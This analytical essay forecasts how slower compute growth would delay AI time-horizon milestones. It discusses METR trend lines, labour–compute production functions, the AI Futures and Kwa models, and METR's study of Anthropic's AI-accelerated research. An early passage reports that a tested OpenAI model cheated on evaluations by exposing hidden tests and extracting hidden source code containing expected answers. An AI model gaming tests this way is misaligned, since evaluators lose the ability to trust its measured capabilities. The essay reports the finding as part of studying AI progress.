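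This doesn't test the claim that slower compute growth delays the horizon, because OpenAI's compute growth has not yet slowed. But it leaves fewer doublings for a slowdown to delay. Starting from 40 hours in September 2026, a 50% time horizon of one work-month is two doublings away. Agents would reach it in about April 2027 at the recent doubling time of 3.6 months, and in late 2027 even if doubling took seven months. A slowdown that starts in 2028 or later would therefore not delay it. Agents would reach it as late as 2033 only if horizon growth immediately fell to less than a fifth of its old pace of one doubling every seven months.

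The projected date for a time horizon of one work-year at 50% success is more sensitive to a slowdown. That horizon is 5.6 doublings away, so agents would reach it in late 2029 if each doubling took seven months. If compute growth halved in January 2029, the date would move to late 2030. At the faster recent pace, agents would reach it in spring 2028, before the slowdown.

Weaknesses in the latest measurements also affect these dates. For example, the measurements rely on estimated human times, and some agents cheat. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same basic agent software. In some intermediate submissions, the model included code that exposed a task's hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR reported that the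 measured horizon depended heavily on how it detected and treated such attempts.

If the true time horizon in September 2026 was half the reported one, the projected date for a one-month horizon at 50% success would be one doubling later, in mid-2027 at the recent pace or mid-2028 if the horizon doubles every seven months. A slowdown in 2029 would still come too late to affect either date.

### Milestones measured on real work

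Milestones based on work inside AI companies are much further off, and a slowdown would affect them more. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam puts the 80% time horizon on real tasks at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks and faulty tools.

A 16-minute horizon would have to double 9.3 times to reach a work-month, almost exactly as many times as Mythos Preview's 3.1-hour horizon would have to double to reach a work-year. If the horizon doubled every seven months from October 2026, agents would reach a real work-month at 80% success in early 2032, or in mid-2035 if compute growth halved in January 2029. If it doubled every four months, they would get there in late 2029, or in late 2030 with the same slowdown.

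It isn't clear which pace fits real work better. Naam finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than benchmark-based forecasts predicted. OpenAI's figures for longer tasks look more favourable. In October, its agents succeeded on an estimated 35% of research tasks that take a person four to eight hours, whereas in March they had succeeded on only 23% of tasks half as long. At success rates in that range, the length of task that agents could handle more than doubled in seven months. One company's estimates over seven months cannot settle the question, and they don't show whether horizons at high reliability are growing as fast.

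A task of a given length in these figures is also harder than one of the same length on METR's scale, because METR times people who are new to the projects they work on. A task that takes an OpenAI researcher one work-month would therefore count as several months on METR's scale, so the later dates partly reflect a more demanding milestone.

### A projection from the size of data centres

Dates can also shift because companies build the largest training sites late. The forum post *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* extends METR's trend lines to 2030. It projects a one-month horizon at the end of 2027 under the recent four-month doubling time, and at the end of 2029 under the long-run rate. One reader commented with a projection based on power.

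The commenter expected training compute to keep growing on trend through 2026, when individual AI companies would complete sites of about one gigawatt (GW). Models trained at those sites would keep improving on schedule through 2027. To stay on trend after that, a company would need a 5 GW site by 2028, and the commenter saw too little evidence of such plans to count on it. Completion in 2029–2031 seemed more likely, which fits the lengthening construction times that Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* describes.

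The projection then takes three steps:

1. On the old trend, a 5 GW site in 2028 would produce models in 2029 with the horizon that the long-run line gives for 2029.
2. The expansion of reinforcement learning had pushed the whole line forward once, by up to a year. The same models would therefore have the horizon that the old line gives for 2030.
3. If the site is one to three years late, those models arrive in 2030–2032.

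The old line puts the 2030 time horizon above one month at 50% success but below one month at 80%. So on this projection, agents in 2030–2032 would complete half of month-long tasks but not 80% of them. The commenter expected growth to slow further after that, because a 5 GW site would cost about $200 billion, with $140 billion for computing equipment and $60 billion for buildings, cooling and power supply.

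This result is milder than the forecast by Whitfill and colleagues, which has a one-month 50% horizon arriving in 2033. The difference comes mainly from the one-year head start that the commenter credits to reinforcement learning, and from a slowdown that delays one generation of models instead of permanently lowering the growth rate. Both projections now look late for the 50% milestone, since METR's latest figure is ahead of even the faster line in the post, which reaches a horizon of one work week in spring 2027.

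Stating the site size in gigawatts also ties the projection to the efficiency of 2025 chips. Computing power per watt has since grown about 1.4-fold a year, so by 2028 a site of about 2 GW could supply roughly the compute that would have taken 5 GW in 2025. However, OpenAI's forecast of "low double-digit" gigawatts for 2027 covers all its sites, including capacity for serving users, so it doesn't guarantee a single training site as large as the commenter had in mind.

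### How far the dates can be trusted

*Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* advises against extending the trend lines much past one work-month. Progress will probably speed up once AI systems automate significant parts of AI research, but limits on chips, power and other inputs might slow compute growth around 2030. Because these changes would have opposite effects on the trend, it isn't obvious whether the lines should be steeper or flatter.

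Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) expresses the same doubt about extrapolating four years ahead. It adds that horizons could grow faster than exponentially once agents reach this level of generality.

The milestone's meaning also becomes less certain as tasks get longer. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* suggests reading a one-month horizon as a new hire's first project, or as what a researcher who has just changed teams could do in a month, but says the metric does not yet define very long horizons precisely.

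The post still leans towards the fast line. Its author expected AI research to be automated by the end of 2028, before any of the 2029 slowdowns in the table would begin. If that happened, compute growth in 2029 might matter far less than the delay rule implies, because the rule holds only while better methods depend on more compute. Otherwise, a shortage of chips, power or money could delay the work-year dates most. At the long-run pace, those dates range from late 2031 to mid-2039, depending only on compute growth.

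## Whether AI-driven research can make up for slower compute growth

Forecasts of long delays to work-year horizons assume that methods improve only as fast as companies can add compute for experiments. If AI agents took over much of the research, methods might keep improving after compute growth slowed, which would shorten the delays. METR estimates that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, mostly because the company uses its own AI in research. But Anthropic's compute was growing quickly the whole time, so this doesn't show how well AI-driven research would work if compute growth slowed.

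### The loop and its limits

The loop has four steps:

1. A company trains a better model.
2. Agents built on that model write code, run experiments and analyse results, so the research staff get more done.
3. The extra research produces better methods, which raise effective compute without any new chips.
4. The next model is better still and takes over a larger share of the research.

Compute limits the third step because researchers need chips to test whether a new method works. If a company had ten times as many researchers and the same chips, each researcher would have a tenth of the compute. But some work, such as fixing bugs, needs few chips, and better judgement about which experiments to run gets more out of the same chips.

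The second limit is the work that AI can't yet do. Suppose AI does a fraction f of the research tasks almost instantly and people do the rest. By Amdahl's law, the work then goes 1/(1 − f) times as fast. Automating 50% of it makes it 2 times as fast, 90% makes it 10 times as fast and 99% makes it 100 times as fast. This is a gain in labour only, and the effect on research output depends on how well labour can replace compute.

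### How far labour can replace compute

Economists describe the trade-off with a production function, a formula that turns inputs into output:

R = (a × L^ρ + (1 − a) × E^ρ)^(1/ρ)

R is research output, L is research labour and E is experiment compute, each measured as a multiple of today's level. The weight a sets the importance of labour, and ρ sets how easily one input can replace the other. At ρ = 1 they are perfect substitutes. At ρ = 0 the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function that Whitfill and colleagues used to add researchers to their model. When ρ is negative the inputs are complements, and if compute stays at today's level, no amount of labour can raise output above (1 − a)^(1/ρ).

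The table shows how much research output rises when labour grows and compute stays fixed. The middle columns use a compute weight of 0.67, the share that Ho and Whitfill estimated, and the last column weights labour and compute equally.

| ρ | Ten times the labour | Unlimited labour | Unlimited labour, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0× | no limit | no limit |
| 0 | 2.1× | no limit | no limit |
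| −0.15 | 2.0× | 14× | about 100× |
| −0.5 | 1.7× | 2.2× | 4× |
| −1 | 1.4× | 1.5× | 2× |

Researchers disagree about which row is right. Whitfill and Wu's estimates of ρ are positive or negative depending on whether they account for experiments at the scale of frontier models. With equal weights, a ρ of −0.2 gives a ceiling of 32, close to the 30-fold speed-up in Tom Davidson's essay for the research organisation Forethought.

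Current evidence can't distinguish ρ = 0 from ρ = −0.15. Ten times the labour raises output 2.1-fold in the first case and 2.0-fold in the second, a difference far too small to detect in a company's records. Which value is right only matters once AI has multiplied research labour many times over, because more labour can raise output at most 14-fold if ρ = −0.15 but without limit if ρ = 0.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects companies to turn to research that needs less compute once they have vast amounts of AI labour. That would raise the weight on labour, which would in turn raise the ceiling.

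### How fast AI labour would have to grow

The steady-state formula for horizon growth with researchers included gives the extra research labour needed to offset a slowdown in compute growth. If compute growth halves from 3.5-fold a year, g_R falls by 0.63. With compute's weight at 0.67 and λ/β at 0.95, this lowers the bracketed term in the formula by 1.02. Each unit of extra labour growth adds back only 0.31, so labour growth would have to rise by about 3.3. That means multiplying research labour by 26 every year, on top of ordinary hiring.

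AI labour is unlikely to grow that fast for long. Epoch AI estimates that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to November 2026. If better methods also let the same chips do three times as much AI work each year, AI labour would grow about 14-fold a year. It could grow faster for a while as agents took over from people, but a one-time tenfold increase in research labour would eventually make methods only about twice as good as they would otherwise have been, and the horizon 1.4 times as long.

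The calculation so far takes AI labour as given, but in a software-only singularity, better methods increase it. Suppose compute is fixed, AI does all the research and each 1% improvement in methods yields 1% more AI labour. That labour then improves methods by a further a × λ/β percent. With a at 0.33 and λ/β at 0.95, this is 0.31%, which in turn leads to about 0.1%, and so on. The total improvement, including the original 1%, levels off at about 1.5%.

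The loop keeps going without new compute only if a × λ/β is at least 1. Even if research needed no compute (a = 1), the product would be only 0.95. Better models may make each AI researcher more capable as well as cheaper to run. If each 1% improvement in methods were equivalent to more than about 3.2% extra labour, the loop would sustain itself even with compute's weight at 0.67.

A feedback loop from AI-driven research that fades over time would still speed up the growth of time horizons, but that growth would still depend on compute. If AI did all the research, and its labour grew with both methods and chips, the steady-state constant (1 + λ/β) would rise from 1.95 to about 2.4. Horizons would then grow about a fifth faster for any given growth in compute, but halving compute growth would still halve horizon growth.

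### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) extends the trend of time horizon against effective compute as far as an "automated coder", an AI that could replace a company's entire coding staff. Along the way, growth in compute and labour can slow, which makes time horizons grow more slowly, while AI's help with research speeds their growth up.

After that milestone, the forecast depends on what the group calls research taste, meaning skill at setting directions, choosing experiments and learning from them. Automating code matters less and less because the project runs short of compute for experiments. Better taste can still speed up progress with the same chips by getting more out of each experiment. If taste improves quickly enough, each doubling of capability takes less time than the last, even with no growth in compute. If the difficulty of finding good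 ideas grows faster than taste improves, the acceleration dies out and further progress needs more chips. The simulations include both outcomes.

In most of these simulations, more than half of the progress towards very capable AI comes from software. A compute slowdown would therefore affect the forecast less than it would affect one based on training compute alone. But much of the software progress comes from experiments, which also use compute.

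In December 2025, the model's median date for the automated coder was late 2030 with Lifland's parameters. He put his own median at mid-2032, mainly because he expected the model to contain mistakes he hadn't found and because it doesn't treat training data as a separate constraint. His 10th percentile was mid-2027 and his 90th was 2085. The group's previous model gave dates three to five years earlier, largely because it assumed a greater AI speedup to research before coding was fully automated.

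Lifland estimated a 30% chance of reaching superintelligence within a year of the automated coder and a 60% chance within three years, compared with 26% and 43% from the model alone. He raised the three-year figure partly because AI might by then speed up the design and production of hardware, which the model leaves out. So although he was optimistic about AI-driven research, he expected some of the acceleration to come from more compute.

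Forecasts from models of automated research can depend heavily on the inputs. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, an older example, originally gave 2040 as the date for artificial general intelligence (AGI). AI Futures Project reports that with updated data, the model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s, because compute and algorithms both improved faster than Davidson had expected.

### When each doubling gets easier or harder

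Thomas Kwa notes in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* that changing one of the AI Futures Model's 33 parameters can move its forecast for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. That parameter, the "doubling difficulty growth factor", sets how much more or less effective compute each doubling of the time horizon needs than the one before.

A small change compounds quickly. Suppose the first doubling takes seven months and agents need nine doublings to reach a milestone.

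| Each doubling compared with the last | Time for nine doublings |
|---|---|
| 10% less time | 43 months |
| the same time | 63 months |
| 10% more time | 95 months |

In the first row, the horizon would become infinite after 70 months, because each doubling takes less time than the last and the times have a finite sum. AI Futures Project thinks something like this has to happen eventually, because an AI that outperforms people at tasks of every length has no finite horizon. Kwa considers time horizons too poorly defined to determine the parameter. The uncertainty about it is larger than most of the delays a compute slowdown would cause. The parameter also affects those delays, since a company whose compute growth is slowing reaches hard doublings late but easy ones with little delay.

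### Kwa's eight-parameter model

Kwa's alternative, published in February 2026, leaves out time horizons and has eight parameters. Its two equations are

dS/dt = (L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

f = σ(v × (ln(C × S) − ln E_half))

S is the efficiency of software, C is compute, L is human labour and f is the fraction of AI research tasks that AI can do. The first equation is close to the one that Whitfill and colleagues use for algorithmic progress, and β again makes each improvement harder to find. It differs in the term L/(1 − f), which applies Amdahl's law. People concentrate on the tasks that remain, so their labour goes further. The second equation gives f, using the same S-curve as METR's horizon fit, and f reaches one half when effective compute equals E_half. With a larger v, the same gain in effective compute automates more work.

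Kwa drew each parameter from a range based on other models and on conversations with colleagues:

- Software efficiency was improving fivefold a year in January 2026.
- AI could do between 25% and 50% of the tasks at that date, which would speed up labour by 1.3 to 2 times.
- Labour accounts for 12% to 35% of the returns to research, and compute for the rest.
- Going from 50% to 73% automation takes an increase in effective compute of between 4-fold and 67-fold.

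Kwa assumes that compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029. Its annual growth then falls gradually from 2-fold in 2030 to 1.25-fold in 2058, roughly as in the AI Futures Model. Human labour doubles each year until 2029 and then grows 10% a year. On these assumptions, the median date for automating 99% of AI research is 2032, though Kwa's note gives both "mid-2032" and "late 2032".

Several assumptions are deliberately cautious, namely that AI never automates all of the work, that progress never becomes faster than exponential by itself, and that automated tasks can't substitute for those people still have to do. The Cobb-Douglas link between labour and compute is less cautious. It implies that unlimited compute and a fixed staff would give unlimited progress, which Lifland finds implausible, so the AI Futures Model uses a median ρ of −0.15 instead. Kwa replies that the ratio of labour to compute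 changes only 10- to 100-fold over the period, too little for the choice to matter much.

Kwa's equations suggest that AI research can't make up for lost compute, although the result looks like evidence that it can because Kwa assumes compute growth slows. With every parameter at the middle of its range, raising automation from 37.5% to 99% multiplies effective labour by about 60 but research output by 2.4. Three years of compute growing 2.6-fold a year multiply research output by about 7. Kwa also finds that compute growth affects research output more than labour growth does.

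Solving the equations at those midpoints gives 99% automation in late 2032, the same as the later of Kwa's two dates. The table shows how much AI-driven research can make up if compute growth slows to 1.4-fold a year from January 2029, about the rate if spending stayed flat. In the second row, AI's boost to labour stays at its January 2026 level.

| | Kwa's compute path | Growth of 1.4× from 2029 | Delay |
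|---|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up research more and more | late 2032 | late 2035 | nearly 3 years |
| AI's help stays at its 2026 level | autumn 2033 | early 2037 | about 3½ years |

AI-driven research brings both dates forward, but it removes only about a fifth of the delay. One run at the midpoints doesn't represent Kwa's full range of simulations, and a larger labour share would let AI make up more of the delay. The model uses cautious assumptions about automation and generous ones about substitution, and a compute freeze in 2029 still delays its forecast dates by years.

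Kwa thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless developers deliberately slow down or progress "hits a wall". He means that growth in compute and human labour slows around 2030, and companies find no new architecture and nothing new to scale. He couldn't test his model on earlier years because AI did too little research before 2025 to have a detectable effect.

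### METR's study of Anthropic

The best direct evidence on the loop comes from METR's study of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the study from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

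METR found that scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Taking its other evidence into account, METR judged that the true speed-up on well-specified tasks was about twofold, but wouldn't be surprised by 1.3-fold or threefold.

The data include three unreleased models that finished training between July and October, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports. They matter because public models alone fit a different story, in which Claude Mythos Preview was a single step up and the slope afterwards was the old one. With the internal models included, the blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues, that story no longer fits, and the estimate rises from about 1.7 to 1.9. (RSI stands for recursive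 self-improvement, another name for the loop.)

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026, but thought that other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but couldn't account for how long it had lasted. Staff told METR that most of the gain came from using AI as an assistant. Autonomous research by AI was only beginning to contribute.

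METR found no sign that a shortage of training compute, experiment compute, data or ideas would hold Anthropic back in the next 12 months. It wasn't confident in this assessment, which had changed several times as it received more information. Anthropic was also adding chips quickly, so the finding is only weak evidence of how its research would go with a fixed supply.

### How firm the estimate is

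METR reran the benchmark analysis with different methods and sets of models, and found speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9. The speed-up was 1.4 when models from all developers were included. Bot Mutiny reports that METR gives two possible explanations for this lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, so that it was partly catching up, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

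Toby Ord also gets 1.4, using a different method. He treats Mythos as a one-off jump from a much larger training run and measures the remaining slope. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research replied that the test scores were only the part of METR's evidence that Anthropic left in, and were never the main part. Karthik Tadepalli, an economist, checked the result against public data expecting to cast doubt on it, but Rodriguez reports that the check convinced Tadepalli.

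Outsiders can't check the rest, because Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public. From the roughly 100 pages METR submitted, it removed the analysis of bottlenecks and most of the reasoning behind the 80%. METR notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a reply quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially harmful and would help other companies go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

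Staff estimates of their own productivity gains are much larger than the measured speed-up. The Indian Express reports that users of Anthropic's most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the figure staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. The figures come from informal polls and interviews.

Other measures of how much AI raises productivity have known flaws. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that code written per engineer in the second quarter of 2026 was eight times its earlier level, but said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Anthropic also suggested a fourfold productivity gain from Mythos. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argued that, taken literally, this would mean the company was indifferent between its AI tools and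 having every technical employee work four hours for each hour on the clock, which it judged very unlikely. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI doubled the value of their work in March 2026, up from 1.3 times a year earlier. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew of studies in which people overestimated how much AI helped them.

A large gain in labour productivity can produce a much smaller gain in AI progress. Under a Cobb-Douglas production function with a labour share of 0.33, making staff 12 times as productive raises research output 2.3-fold. Only about half of progress in the compute-only model comes from algorithms, so total progress would be about 1.6 times as fast, towards the low end of METR's range.

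The study also bears on the dispute over ρ. If AI caused 80% of the increase in a 1.9-fold speed-up, it added 0.72 to an original pace of 1. If about half of the original pace came from algorithms, AI raised the algorithmic part from 0.5 to about 1.2, or 2.4-fold. At ρ = −0.5, with compute's weight at 0.67, even unlimited labour couldn't raise research output more than 2.2-fold. METR's central estimate therefore suggests that labour and compute are not strong complements, at least at the scale Anthropic has reached. The evidence isn't decisive, since a speed-up of 1.5 would need research output to rise only 1.8-fold, which is possible at ρ = −0.5.

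### What the speed-up would be worth in a slowdown

Suppose Anthropic's compute growth halved and its progress halved with it, as the compute-only model predicts. A company improving at 1.9 times its rate from before October 2025 would drop to 0.95 times that rate. AI-driven research would then have made up nearly all of the loss relative to a forecast based on the older trend. With Ord's figure of 1.4, the pace would drop to 0.7 times the old rate. If AI's contribution held up fully while everything else halved, the pace would stay at about 1.3 times the old rate.

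Time horizons have recently doubled about every 3.6 months, and that pace presumably already includes whatever AI has added. A forecaster who starts from that pace and adds an extra gain from AI-driven research to offset slower compute growth counts the same gain twice, unless AI's contribution keeps growing. METR can't rule out a much larger speed-up within six months. Benjamin Todd calculates that if the share of research that AI leads keeps rising on Anthropic's own measure, Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027.

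### Anthropic's threshold and its response

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for this kind of acceleration, and the company's account of it changed quickly. The policy defines a doubling as two years of baseline progress in one year. Automation, rather than extra staff or compute, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

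In its August risk report, Anthropic said the acceleration was less than twofold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by 15 July. METR calculated that the private version of the risk report implied a factor of 1.97. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations nevertheless leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it by then.

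On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. A day earlier, it had written in its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. Anthropic doesn't specify in the filing which future models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects, so outsiders can't assess its forecast.

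Anthropic has also begun to slow the cycle in which its models help develop their successors. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January. It will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research that makes later models more capable. Alignment, security and safety work are exempt. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company can verify either the delay or the line between exempt and non-exempt work. A two-week wait is short, but a longer one would lengthen every cycle, regardless of compute growth. Amodei wrote that AI can't yet build its own successor but might be able to soon.

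### Progress on real research tasks

METR measured the speed-up on tasks with clear success criteria, and nobody knows whether messier work has sped up as much. Naam's evidence from OpenAI and Google suggests that it hasn't. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he argues that forecasts built on METR's chart, including those of the AI Futures Project, badly overstate the length of real research tasks that AI can complete, by a margin that grows every month. He attributes the error to benchmarks including only tasks that can be checked mechanically, which favors tidy problems.

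Naam's critique is weaker against the measured speed-up than against forecasts of full automation. An agent that reliably completes only 16-minute tasks can still save a researcher hours by doing many of them, and METR heard that this kind of assistance produced most of the gain at Anthropic. Naam also uses little or no data from Anthropic, because the company hasn't released figures as detailed as OpenAI's. Short horizons on real work matter more later in the loop, when AI has to run projects without people, because under Amdahl's law the speed-up stays small until people have very little left to do.

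In a forecast like the AI Futures Model's, a larger gap between benchmark and real-world time horizons means a longer delay. Naam estimated that OpenAI's benchmark horizon was 33 times its real one, which puts real work about five doublings behind. That is a delay of 20 months if horizons double every four months, and almost three years if they double every seven. The model already allows for some of this, because its users choose how long a benchmark horizon an automated coder needs. But if the gap keeps widening, as Naam finds, no fixed allowance is enough. The automated coder would then arrive later, and more of the growth in horizons would have to happen in years when compute growth is likely to slow.
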